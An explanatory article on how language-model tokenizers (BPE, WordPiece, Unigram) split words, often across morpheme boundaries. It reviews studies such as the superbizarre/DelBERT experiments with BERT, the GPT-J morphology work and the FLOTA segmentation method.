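# Tokenization and word meaning in language models: what happens when words are split in the wrong place

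## How a tokenizer cuts words into pieces

A language model reads text as tokens, which are units from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Each token has its own number and learned vector, and may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte. A tokenizer is the program that turns text into a sequence of tokens, and a segmentation is a particular way of cutting a word into tokens. Common words usually have their own entry in the vocabulary, which makes them single-token words. Other words are split words, which the tokenizer cuts into two or more tokens.

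A tokenizer's cuts sometimes follow the structure of a word and sometimes ignore it. The tokenizer for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, splits "unwearable" into un, wear and able, but its first token for the rare word "superbizarre" is superb. Around 2020, researchers began to test directly whether cuts like that change the meaning a model assigns to a word.

### Why pieces of words

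Earlier neural systems used whole words from a fixed vocabulary. They replaced any word outside it with one shared placeholder for "unknown", so they could neither write the word nor learn anything from seeing it (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021, *Between words and characters*). Translation systems typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words, according to *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), which made pieces of words (subwords) the normal choice. No such list can cover German, because its speakers can always coin new compounds, like the single word for "sewage water treatment plant".

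A tokenizer that splits text into single characters or bytes can represent any text with a small set of symbols. Van der Goot (2026), in *From Bytes to Subwords*, points out that this makes sequences long and that in many writing systems a character has no connection to meaning. Long sequences are a problem because attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, needs computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

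Subwords fall between whole words and single characters. Frequent words get their own vocabulary entries, and the tokenizer builds everything else from smaller pieces. Sennrich and colleagues compared word-level and subword systems on English-to-German translation. On rare words, a word-level system with 300,000 English and 500,000 German entries and a fallback dictionary had an F1 score of 36.8%, while a subword system with 90,000 entries scored 41.8%. F1 combines the share of correct words that appear in the translation with the share of words in the translation that are correct.

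Nearly all widely used language models now split words with one of three algorithms. Among the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in November 2025, van der Goot counted 226 that use byte-pair encoding, 181 that use WordPiece and 88 that use Unigram. Every model whose name gave its size in billions of parameters, usually a sign of a recent text-generating model, used byte-pair encoding. The 500 models had only 255 different tokenizers, so many of them reuse the tokenizer of an older model.

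### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding (BPE) in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. Their version writes every word of a training text as a row of characters followed by an end mark. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. Pairs never cross from one word into the next, so the algorithm needs only a list of words with their counts.

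The example program printed in the paper has such a list: "low" 5 times, "lower" 2, "newest" 6 and "widest" 3. With a dot for the end of a word, it starts like this:

- l o w · (5)
- l o w e r · (2)
- n e w e s t · (6)
- w i d e s t · (3)

The pair e + s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pairs s + t and t + · also reach 9, and w + e comes next with 8. When pairs tie, the program takes the one it found first, here e + s. It then makes the following ten merges.

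| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | n e w es t · and w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | n e w est · and w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | n e w est· and w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w · and lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | low · and low e r · |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | ne w est· |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | new est· |
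| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | wi d est· |

Each merge changes the counts for the next. The pair w + e began with a count of 8, but merge 1 made the e in "newest" part of es, so w + e now appears only in "lower", with a count of 2. The final vocabulary has 21 entries: ten letters, the end mark and ten merged tokens. The two most frequent words, "newest" and "low", have become single tokens. "Lower" is still split into low, e, r, ·, and "widest" into wi, d, est·. The token est· is the English superlative ending, but the algorithm joined those letters only because they often appeared together.

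To cut a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. The word "slowness", for example, is not in the list. Merge 1 joins e and s into es, merges 4 and 5 build low, and no other merge applies, so the result is s, low, n, es, s, ·. One cut falls between "slow" and "-ness", but another splits "slow" and leaves low, a token whose vector comes from a different word. The es that breaks up "-ness" comes from a merge learned from "newest" and "widest".

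Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of merges and still split words in the wrong place. The BPE tokenizer in *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) cuts "undesirable" into "undesi" and "rable". Sennrich and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting in a footnote that some of their segmentations are opaque, meaning that a translator could not work from the separate pieces, and that they expect no benefit from those.

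### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, the algorithm behind BERT's tokenizer, builds its vocabulary much as BPE does, except that it joins the pair that most raises the likelihood of the training text instead of the most frequent pair. It then discards the merges and splits words by a simpler rule. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, removes it, and repeats this with the remainder. Entries for the inside of a word start with ##, so "johanson" may become johan, ##son. If any remainder matches no entry, the whole word becomes the "unknown" token.

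The rule is greedy, meaning it takes the longest match at each step and doesn't go back to change a piece, whatever remains of the word. For "overseasoned", the longest match is overseas, which leaves ##oned.

Unigram comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. It gives every entry a probability and treats the pieces of a text as independent, so a segmentation into pieces x₁ to x_M has the probability

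P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

and the tokenizer picks the segmentation for which P is highest. Suppose un has probability 1 in 1,000 and lucky 1 in 10,000, while unl and ucky each have 1 in a million. Then un + lucky comes to 1 in ten million and unl + ucky to 1 in a trillion. Every extra piece multiplies the total by another small number, so segmentations with few pieces usually win. The vocabulary itself shrinks into shape. Training starts with far too many strings and, in each round, discards perhaps a fifth of them, those whose loss does least harm to the likelihood of the training text.

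One vocabulary permits many segmentations of the same text. In Kudo's example, "Hello World" can be split into Hell, o, world or H, ello, world. A translation model receives the numbers 13586, 137, 255 for the first and 320, 7363, 255 for the second, and the numbers alone don't reveal that the text is the same. The segmentation that a model's own tokenizer produces is the standard segmentation (many papers write "canonical"), and every other valid one is an alternative segmentation.

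### Morphemes, and how often the cuts respect them

Linguists have their own units. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning: "undesirable" has three, un-, desire and -able. The core is the stem, and the parts attached to it are affixes, either prefixes or suffixes. Adding an affix can do two different jobs. Inflection produces another form of the same word, as "wears" from "wear". Derivation produces a new word, as "unwearable" from "wear", and the result is a derived word. (The line between the two is fuzzy in places.)

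People keep deriving new words by adding prefixes and suffixes to existing ones. In *DagoBERT*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2020) point out that "-ness" can attach to practically every English adjective, and that words formed this freely tend to be very rare. Their collection from the discussion site Reddit holds 413,271 different derived words, among them "takeoverness" and "unnicknameable". Of the words with one prefix, 60,236 occurred exactly once, and only 6,611 occurred between 64 and 127 times. A vocabulary built by selecting frequent strings leaves out most of these words, so its tokenizer has to split them.

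That collection contains only derived words, so it doesn't show what share of all rare words are derived. The share depends on the language and the kind of text. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from German parliamentary and web text and found 56 compounds, 21 names and only 5 words with a transparent affix.

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, call a segmentation valid if all its boundaries fall on morpheme boundaries. A valid segmentation doesn't have to separate every morpheme, so tribal, ##ize is a valid cut of "tribalize" even though "tribal" is itself made of "tribe" and "-al". Morphological alignment is the degree to which cuts coincide with morpheme boundaries.

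Dictionary words offer the fairest test, because dictionaries of word structure show where each word should be cut. Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties of Pretrained Language Model Tokenizers*, tested each model's tokenizer on about 11,000 English words with exactly two parts. Both parts were in the model's vocabulary, so the right cut was always possible. BERT's WordPiece cut 66% of the words correctly, the BPE tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 62.5%, and XLNet's Unigram tokenizer 72%, or 76% without the empty start-of-word token that Unigram sometimes adds.

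Comparisons between different models don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the models also differ in training text and vocabulary size. Land and Pinter (2026), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, trained Unigram and BPE on the same text with the same vocabulary size, and the gap between them grew. With 32,768 entries, Unigram found 61% of the morpheme boundaries in a set of English words and BPE found 19%. Doubling the vocabulary lowered BPE's share to 16.5%. Unigram does worse on some words, such as "intended", which it cuts into int, ended, while BPE cuts it into intend, ed. Both cut "decided" wrongly, Unigram into de, cid, ed and BPE into dec, ided.

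The absolute figures are somewhat suspect. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, report that the same kind of score for a BPE tokenizer rises from 0.19 to 0.70 if each test word has a space in front of it, as it would in running text. Most of that increase comes from words that the tokenizer then leaves whole, which count as correct. With whole words left out, BPE rises only from 0.11 to 0.13, and a close relative of Unigram from 0.25 to 0.38. The ranking holds up, but the size of the gap depends a lot on the scoring method.

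Tokenizers can split the same rare word in different places. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) shows how eight models split "anticlinal", a term from geology. BERT, XLNet, ALBERT and T5 split it into "anti", "clin", "al". RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-4 split it into "antic", "l", "inal", and Llama 2 splits it into "ant", "ic", "l", "inal". In the paper's terms, "antic" is under-segmentation because it merges the prefix "anti" into a longer token, and "ant", "ic" is over-segmentation because it splits the prefix. GPT-4's vocabulary has twice as many entries as GPT-2's, but both models split the word the same way.

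### Why prefixed words fare worst in BERT

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, breaks the stems of words with prefixes more often than those of words with suffixes. Hofmann and colleagues measured how often this happened in derived words from Amazon reviews, scientific papers and Reddit. The rate averaged 90% for prefixes and 50% for suffixes, and varied far more among suffixes than among prefixes.

The cause is the ## mark. BERT's vocabulary treats a string at the start of a word and the same string inside a word as separate entries, each with its own vector, and most words have only the word-initial entry. The vocabulary contains desirable, so "desirable" is a single token. In "undesirable" the stem begins at the third letter, where only entries with ## can match, and there is no ##desirable. The longest-match rule also picks und (German for "and") over the shorter un, so the first cut falls one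 letter into the stem. The resulting pieces, without the marks, are und, es, ira, ble. Both un and desirable are in the vocabulary, and another cutting rule, FLOTA, recovers them.

Most stems in BERT's vocabulary can only be used at the start of a word. Hofmann and colleagues counted 20,259 entries that could serve as the base of a derived word, and only 795 of them, about 4%, also have a word-internal form, which BERT marks with ##. "Unwearable" is split correctly because ##wear is one of the 795, but "unallowed" becomes una, ##llo, ##wed. Suffixed words begin with their stem, so the word-initial entry fits, and they are split incorrectly mostly when the stem's spelling changes. For example, "isotopize" drops the final e of "isotope" and becomes iso, ##top, ##ize.

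Other models mark words differently and have similar problems. In *Lost in Space Marking*, Jacobs and Pinter (2022) sort them by which end of the word gets the mark. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 mark the piece that begins a word. With such a tokenizer, "polynomials" can share the token polynomial with its singular, but "neoconservative" cannot share conservative with "conservative". If the mark is on the last piece, as in the original GPT and in the toy corpus above, the reverse is true. Jacobs and Pinter trained Unigram vocabularies of 32,000 entries with each kind of mark on the same raw English text. The vocabulary with marked word beginnings contained 5,170 of 18,794 known English morphemes, and the one with marked word ends contained 6,049. Together they contained 7,898, so each had stems or affixes that the other lacked.

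Today's BPE tokenizers usually mark the start of a word with the space before it, stored as the first character of the token. Land and Meister found 5,178 words in OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary that are one token with the space and two or more without it, or the reverse. For example, "together" can be one token after a space but split into "to" and "gether" without one. They propose putting an explicit marker on both sides of every word, an idea that draws on reverse-engineering of the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models. This gives a whole word the same form in every context. It does not help a stem that follows a prefix, because the stem then has a marker only on its right side, which makes it a different vocabulary entry from the whole word.

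### Four things that occur together

Hofmann and colleagues discuss a few verbs ending in "-ize" that show why it is hard to blame a model's mistakes on bad cuts. The counts are occurrences in the English Wikipedia, the main source of BERT's training text.

| Word | BERT's tokens | Occurrences | Cuts on morpheme boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| finalize | final, ##ize | 2,540 | yes |
| mobilize | mob, ##ili, ##ze | 6,904 | no |
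| tribalize | tribal, ##ize | 0 | yes |
| templatize | te, ##mp, ##lat, ##ize | 0 | no |

A model might misunderstand "templatize" because the word is rare, because it is split into many pieces, because the cuts miss its morpheme boundaries, or because that particular sequence of tokens is unfamiliar to the model. These problems tend to occur together in ordinary text. Rare words are the ones that a tokenizer splits, and a tokenizer that misses a boundary often needs extra pieces to finish the word. In the dictionary test above, every word had two parts, but the standard tokenizers used between 2.23 and 2.30 tokens on average.

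BERT's tokenizer cuts "mobilize" into mob, ##ili, ##ze, which aligns poorly with the word's meaningful parts. But that sequence appeared thousands of times in training, so the model could learn its meaning as a whole, much as it learns a single token. Re-cutting the word as mobile, ##ize would improve the alignment and save a token, but it would also replace a familiar sequence with one that was rare in training. Rare words such as "templatize" are better for testing alignment, because both the standard cut and template, ##ize are new to the model. Even then, the standard cut has four tokens and the better one has two, so comparing them also changes the number of pieces.

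## The first controlled test: BERT reading the same words cut two ways

The 2021 superbizarre study by Hofmann and colleagues was the first to keep the model and the words the same and change only how the words were split. They gave BERT the same derived words in two forms, once split into the pieces its own tokenizer produces and once into stem and affixes, and compared how well it sorted them into broad classes of meaning. They also used research on human readers to predict which words bad splits would hurt most.

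### Stored or computed

People face the same problem when they read "unwearable". They could recall the whole word's meaning from memory, or work it out from un-, wear and -able. *Statistical models of morphology predict eye-tracking measures during visual word recognition* describes the main kinds of theory. In full-form models, people reach every word they know through a representation of the whole word. In full decomposition models, people represent all words as morphemes. Dual-route models allow both.

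*Evidence for morphological composition in compound words using MEG* describes a classic experiment by Taft and Forster that supports the idea that people take words apart. Volunteers saw strings of letters and had to decide whether each one was a word. Neither "dejuvenate" nor "depertoire" is a word, but "dejuvenate" contains the stem of "rejuvenate", while "pertoire" is not a stem. The volunteers took longer to reject strings like "dejuvenate" and often mistook them for words. If people only looked up whole words, neither kind of string should be harder to reject. Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988) similarly found, in *Lexical access and inflectional morphology*, that people had the most trouble with nonwords made entirely of real morphemes.

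There is also evidence that people store whole forms, much of it related to frequency. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) studies storage in language models and reviews the evidence from people. Speakers make fewer inflection errors on frequent words, even regular ones that they could build from parts each time. They also order rare fixed pairs joined by "and" according to general preferences about which word should come first, but follow the habitual order of the particular pair when it is frequent.

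Researchers disagree about how the two routes, if both exist, work together. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* describes the race model of Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder, in which the routes run in parallel. *The Role of Aspect During Deverbal Word Processing in Greek* describes a related model in which the routes interact until they converge on a meaning. In a serial model, readers try memory first and compute a meaning only if they don't find one there.

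Hofmann and colleagues argue that BERT works like a serial dual-route model. Their examples are five verbs ending in "-ize":

- "Stabilize" has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary. Its meaning is stored in the vector of that one token, and there is nothing to put together.
- "Finalize" and "mobilize" have no entry, so BERT receives them in pieces. Both occur thousands of times in Wikipedia, though, and training could adjust BERT's weights (the numbers inside the model that training changes) to those particular sequences. The meaning is still stored, just not in the vocabulary.
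- "Tribalize" and "templatize" don't occur in Wikipedia at all. BERT has no stored meaning for them and has to compute one from the pieces.

Bad cuts should therefore hurt rare words most, and hurt less as words become more frequent. A single-token word has no cuts that could do harm. For a frequent split word, bad cuts do little harm, because the model has learned what the whole sequence means and hardly relies on the individual pieces. For a rare word, the model has only the pieces, whose vectors it learned from other words. If the pieces are tribal and ##ize, those other words are about tribes or are verbs ending in "-ize", and what the model learned from them carries over. If the pieces are te, ##mp and ##lat, the model learned them from words that merely share some letters with "template". For a frequent word such as "mobilize", better cuts could even do harm, because they would replace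 the sequence that BERT has learned.

### Two inputs for one model

DelBERT, short for "Derivation leveraging BERT", is the version of BERT that reads stems and affixes. It has BERT's vocabulary and starts from BERT's trained weights. It differs only in how it cuts words, stripping prefixes and suffixes until it reaches a stem in BERT's vocabulary.

DelBERT puts a hyphen between a prefix and its stem, so "superbizarre" becomes super, -, bizarre. BERT's tokenizer treats the hyphen as a separate token and what follows as a new word, so bizarre can use its word-initial entry, the only kind most stems have. DelBERT also restores letters that a stem loses when a suffix is added, so "isotopize" becomes isotope, ##ize, although the written word has no e after the p.

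Hofmann and colleagues built three datasets of derived words, 422,499 entries in all, each for sorting words into two classes. They took each word's label from the texts in which people used it instead of labeling by hand. A word from Amazon reviews counts as positive or negative depending on the reviews it occurs in, and a word from scientific papers belongs to physics or computer science depending on the papers. This makes very large datasets possible, but the labels are noisy, because a harmless word that happens to appear in a few angry reviews is labeled negative.

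To see how solvable the task is, the researchers had people classify samples of 100 words. The participants got between 71% and 78% right, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target for a model.

Hofmann and colleagues then gave BERT and DelBERT the same fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on labelled examples for one task. Each input was a single word with no surrounding sentence. Fine-tuning involves some chance, so they repeated it with 20 random seeds for each model and averaged the results.

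### How much the better cuts helped

DelBERT scored higher on all three datasets. The scores are F1 on words that the models had not seen in fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Choice | Words | BERT | DelBERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | positive or negative | 239,727 | .624 | .639 | .015 |
| ArXiv | physics or computer science | 97,410 | .700 | .723 | .023 |
| Reddit | entertainment or discussion | 85,362 | .664 | .701 | .037 |

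The gaps, from 1.5 to 3.7 points, are larger than they look, because random guessing between two classes scores about .5. BERT's score on the Amazon words is .124 above that. The better cuts raised BERT's margin over chance by about 12% on Amazon and ArXiv and 23% on Reddit. This seems a fairer way to describe the effect, but it is still far from turning a failing model into a successful one. BERT with its ordinary cuts already handles most of the words that DelBERT handles.

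Hofmann and colleagues also trained versions that received only the stem of each word, or only its affixes. The stem-only versions did much better than the affix-only versions, but neither did as well as those given the complete word cut into its parts. This is to be expected from the tasks, since a word that contains "kinetic" probably comes from a physics paper whatever its prefix, while the prefix "in-" is about as common in one field as in the other.

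That also limits what we can learn about meaning from the study. A model can put "unwearable" in the right class by connecting it with clothes and complaints, without recognizing that it means the opposite of "wearable". The three tasks measure whether a model grasps a word's approximate meaning, but they hardly test whether it understands how an affix changes the meaning of a stem.

The researchers sorted the words into low-, middle- and high-frequency bins. DelBERT's advantage was larger for rarer words than for frequent ones, as the stored-or-computed account predicts. This result is the strongest evidence for that account, because a general defect in BERT's tokenizer that made every split word a little worse would have shown up in all three bins.

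DelBERT also gained more on words with prefixes (.023) than on words with suffixes (.013). BERT's tokenizer breaks the stem in 90% of prefixed words and 50% of suffixed words. If the whole gain comes from words with broken stems, the average gain on those words is roughly .023 / 0.9 ≈ .026 for prefixed words and .013 / 0.5 = .026 for suffixed words. The agreement to the third decimal is luck, since all four numbers are averages over many affixes and datasets, but the similarity suggests that a broken stem does about the same damage whether the affix is a prefix or a suffix.

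Hofmann and colleagues tested the connection more carefully with regressions over individual affixes. They asked whether an affix's error rate, the share of its words in which BERT's tokenizer breaks the stem, predicted DelBERT's gain on that affix. DelBERT gained more on affixes with higher error rates. Suffixes suit this test better than prefixes because their error rates vary much more.

### What goes wrong inside a bad cut

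The study also lists individual words that DelBERT classified correctly and BERT didn't, and BERT splits these words badly in more than one way. For each word, Hofmann and colleagues averaged the likelihood that a model gave to the true class over its 20 fine-tuned copies. In the listed examples, this average is above one half for DelBERT and below one half for BERT.

"Overseasoned" is a complaint about food, but BERT splits it into overseas and ##oned, neither of which relates to seasoning. It splits "inkinetic", a word from physics papers, into ink, ##ine and ##tic. In both cases, the first token is a real word with a strong but unrelated meaning. "Superbizarre" is probably the worst case for a sentiment task, because its first token is superb, a word of praise.

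BERT splits "isotopize" into iso, ##top and ##ize, which keeps the suffix but breaks up the stem, "isotope". None of these pieces is as misleading as "overseas", but the split removes the token that would have linked the word to physics.

A cut can also produce a false affix. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "unicycle". A BPE tokenizer cuts it into un, icy, cle, and a Unigram tokenizer into un, i, cycle. Both cuts split the prefix "uni-" and leave un, which looks like a negation.

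These examples help separate the effects of bad cuts and extra pieces, which kept occurring together at the end of the previous section. BERT splits "overseasoned" into two tokens. DelBERT uses at least three, counting the hyphen, yet gets the word right. Both versions split "inkinetic" into three. So at least for words like these, the number of pieces can't be what causes the mistakes. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate the errors, so they don't show how common each kind is.

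### What else changed along with the cuts

DelBERT's input differs from BERT's in more than the position of the cuts, and the study's main comparison can't separate the differences.

The hyphen lets a stem after a prefix use its word-initial vector, which is far better trained than its word-internal vector, if the latter exists at all. It also marks the prefix as a prefix, because BERT's training data contained many hyphenated words. A defender of BERT's tokenizer could say that "super-bizarre" is simply easier English than "superbizarre". Restoring the spelling helps in a different way. A separate program uses English spelling to recognise "isotope" before BERT receives any input, and a tokenizer that only cuts the letters of "isotopize" could not produce that token.

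The rough calculation above gives some reason to think that the hyphen isn't the main source of the gain. Only prefixed words get one, and if it helped much by itself, they should have gained clearly more per broken stem than suffixed words. The later FLOTA experiments by Hofmann and colleagues tested this more directly. They used neither hyphens nor restored spellings, and BERT still gained from better cuts, though on a different classification task.

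Gow-Smith and colleagues returned to two of the original three tasks. They trained RoBERTa models, close relatives of BERT, from scratch on English Wikipedia, each with a different tokenizer and a vocabulary of 16,000 entries. Two of the tokenizers were ordinary BPE and Unigram. The other two were versions of these in which a token cannot contain a space, so a stem has the same entry at the start of a word and after a prefix. No model was given hyphens or a parser that knows English morphemes. The alignment column in this table shows how well each tokenizer's cuts match the morpheme boundaries of rare derived words from Reddit, also as an F1 score but out of 100.

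| Tokenizer | Alignment | ArXiv task | Reddit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 38.6 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| BPE, no spaces in tokens | 48.0 | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Unigram | 61.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| Unigram, no spaces in tokens | 69.2 | 72.3 | 68.8 |

The BPE model does about as well as BERT (70.0 and 66.4). The best Unigram model matches DelBERT's 72.3 on ArXiv, and it reached 72.5 when each model trained for the same number of passes through Wikipedia. On Reddit it scores 68.8 or 69.0, below DelBERT's 70.1. So a tokenizer can provide all of the gain from DelBERT's extra help on scientific words, and more than half of the gain on Reddit words.

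Between the table's first two rows, taking spaces out of the BPE tokens raised alignment by more than nine points but barely improved performance on either task. From the top of the table to the bottom, alignment rose by about 30 points and performance by only about two. Alignment therefore should not be treated as a measure of how well a model will understand words, even though the two mostly rise together. Each tokenizer had only one pretraining run, followed by ten rounds of fine-tuning, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

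Gow-Smith and colleagues left out the sentiment task because they thought too many of its words carry no information about sentiment. That's a reasonable explanation for why the Amazon gap was the smallest, since splitting a word differently can't reveal sentiment it doesn't carry.

They also point out that the dataset contains only words whose stems are tokens in BERT's vocabulary. This strengthens the original study, because missing stems can't explain BERT's failures. But it also means that the measured gain applies only to words for which a good cut exists. Many rare words have stems that aren't in the vocabulary, and DelBERT's method can't help with those.

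### Single words, names and larger models

The study presented words alone, but people rarely read them that way. A sentence about a restaurant would give a model most of the meaning of "overseasoned", however the tokenizer split it. If so, the study measures the effect of bad cuts where it is largest. Two later studies put words back into text. The FLOTA experiments use words in the titles of scientific papers, and *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compares words in sentences.

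Another objection is that BERT dates from 2018 and is small, and a larger model trained on more text could have learned to cope with bad pieces. In *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024) trained models at four scales, from about 6 million parameters and 250 million tokens of text to about 370 million parameters and 23 billion tokens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.) At each scale they compared ordinary WordPiece with a version that has no ## marks. Ordinary WordPiece cuts "overpriced" into over, ##pr, ##iced, while the version without marks cuts it into over, price, d. Removing the marks doesn't fix every word, since "undesirable" still begins with und.

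They tested the models on the ArXiv and Reddit words from the superbizarre study and the titles from the FLOTA study. The figures are average F1 scores.

| Parameters | Single words, WordPiece | Single words, no marks | Titles, WordPiece | Titles, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 65.7 | 66.9 | 19.5 | 23.6 |
| 21 million | 66.2 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 43.1 |
| 98 million | 67.3 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
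| 370 million | 68.6 | 69.5 | 55.0 | 55.2 |

On single words, the advantage of the better cuts stays close to one point at every model size. On titles, it is large for the smaller models but almost disappears at 370 million parameters. This seems to be what the two objections together predict. With enough training, a model can use the surrounding words to make up for a bad cut, but when a rare word appears alone, even a larger model has only the pieces to work from.

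In the single-word column, a model 60 times as large as the smallest one, trained on 90 times as much text, scores 2.9 points higher. On the same two tasks, DelBERT averaged 71.2 and BERT 68.2, a 3.0-point gain from cutting the words differently. For isolated rare words, good cuts seem to have helped about as much as the extra size and text, though the comparison is loose because the models and the training differ. All of these models are smaller than today's text-generating models, which have billions of parameters, so the results don't settle whether the one-point gap persists at that size.

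In the 2024 study, the better cuts hurt performance on one task, finding unusual names in social media text. The version without marks was worse there by 2.5 points on average. Gow-Smith and colleagues suspect that a model that is better at building a meaning from parts will also do so when the parts mean nothing, as in a new name. The superbizarre datasets contain no names, only derived words, which stem-and-affix cuts should help most, so the gains on them don't show that such cuts help with rare words in general.

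### How a model stores derived words

In 2021, the idea that BERT stores the meanings of frequent words in its weights was an inference, because nobody could inspect the weights and find "mobilize" there. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested for this kind of storage in GPT-J, a text-generating model. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each word appeared in it.

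The test uses nouns that English makes from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability), and those in "-ish" always take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. If GPT-J had learned a rule such as "adjectives in -ish take -ness", it could make "selfishness" without needing a stored copy. The frequency of "selfishness" in the Pile would then not affect how strongly GPT-J prefers it to "selfishity".

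To check this, the researchers took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how much more probable that noun was than the other according to GPT-J. The preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for nouns that occur at most 10 times. This was true for every class of adjective and each of the 12 prompts, even in the classes with almost no exceptions. So GPT-J seems to store individual derived words, including those that a rule could have produced.

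GPT-J stores considerable detail. Across 48,995 adjectives, it preferred the noun that is more frequent in the Pile 89.5% of the time. It did so 84% of the time even for adjectives ending in "-ive", where the suffix is a poor guide.

To test GPT-J on words it cannot have stored, the researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings, such as "cormasive" and "friquish", and asked which noun it preferred. They compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs that had learned from the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One program derives rules, and the other keeps all the examples and decides by similarity to them. For regular endings the two programs make the same choices, so comparing them with GPT-J doesn't show which one it resembles more. For "-ous", the best similarity program agreed with GPT-J on 70% of the choices and the best rule program on 66%. For "-ive", the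 figures were 69% and 66%, which are too close to count as a difference.

The two programs disagree on the invented adjective "pepulative". Most adjectives that end in "-lative" take "-ity", so the rule program chooses "-ity". But the similar adjective "manipulative" becomes "manipulativeness" 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The similarity program that counts every occurrence of a word chooses "-ness", and so does GPT-J.

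The evidence from invented words is thin, and the evidence from frequency is much better. Together they blur the 2021 paper's distinction between stored and computed words. On this account, a new word's form comes from its resemblance to many stored words, and a word is frequent when its own stored trace outweighs those of similar words. The earlier prediction still holds, since rare words depend on what the model learned from other words. But the harm from a bad split now looks a bit different. If shared tokens help a model treat two words as alike, then splitting "overseasoned" into overseas, ##oned groups it with the wrong words. Applying the GPT-J result here is a guess, though, because the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" concerns form, and the superbizarre tasks concern meaning.

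Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study also found a difference between GPT-J and human readers. It used 2,835 rare English words for which an older study had collected familiarity ratings. About a third of them (1,005), like "precancellation", can be analysed as a simpler word plus affixes. People rate such words as more familiar than other rare words, presumably because they know the parts, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities than the rest. How often a word occurs in the Pile explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings.

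The researchers' explanation is that people generalize over the distinct words they know, while GPT-J is driven by how often each word occurs. GPT-4, a larger model, did no better. On the invented adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", it agreed with the majority of 22 English speakers on 44% and 40% of the choices, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J. GPT-J's BPE tokenizer may also contribute to the missing familiarity effect, though the study did not test this. BPE often cuts words across their morphemes, which could keep the model from recognizing familiar parts in a rare word.

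## FLOTA: keeping the longest known pieces of a word

DelBERT needed a separate program with rules for English prefixes, suffixes and spelling, so using it in another language required new rules. A year later, Hofmann and colleagues published a repair called FLOTA (Few Longest Token Approximation), which needs only the vocabulary a model already has and adds no tokens or parameters. They hypothesized that a tokenizer can do better by losing a few letters of a word than by keeping every letter and breaking the stem.

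### The longest piece first

FLOTA throws away the tokenizer's rule for cutting words and keeps its list of entries. A word that has its own entry stays whole. For any other word, the algorithm works like this:

1. Go through all the unbroken strings of letters in the word, from the longest to the shortest, and from left to right among strings of the same length. Stop at the first one that is a vocabulary entry.
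2. Store that string and its position, and replace each of its letters in the word with a hyphen.
3. Repeat with what remains, until there are only hyphens left or the algorithm has found k pieces.
4. Put the pieces in the order in which they occur in the word, and drop any letters that remain.

The only setting is k, the maximum number of pieces per word.

To split "undesirable", FLOTA first looks up the whole eleven-letter word in the vocabulary, then its two ten-letter substrings, and finds none of them. It then tries the three nine-letter substrings and finds the last one, "desirable", on the sixth lookup. It replaces those nine letters with hyphens, leaving only "un" to match. In the second round it finds "un". Only hyphens are left, so it stops and returns "un", "desirable". BERT's own tokenizer splits the word into "und", "es", "ira", "ble".

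The hyphens prevent FLOTA from joining letters that were not adjacent in the original word. Suppose a vocabulary contains un, wear, able and unable, but not wearable. In "unwearable", FLOTA first finds wear. If it then closed the gap, the remaining letters would spell "unable", which is in the vocabulary but unrelated to "unwearable". With the hyphens in place, it finds able and then un.

In the same example, k = 3 gives un, wear, able. With k = 2, the algorithm stops after wear and able, so the model reads "wearable," the opposite of the original word. "Undesirable" keeps its prefix at k = 2 because "desirable" is a single vocabulary entry, but loses it at k = 1. FLOTA selects short pieces last, so a low k drops them first, and in English they include most of the negative prefixes.

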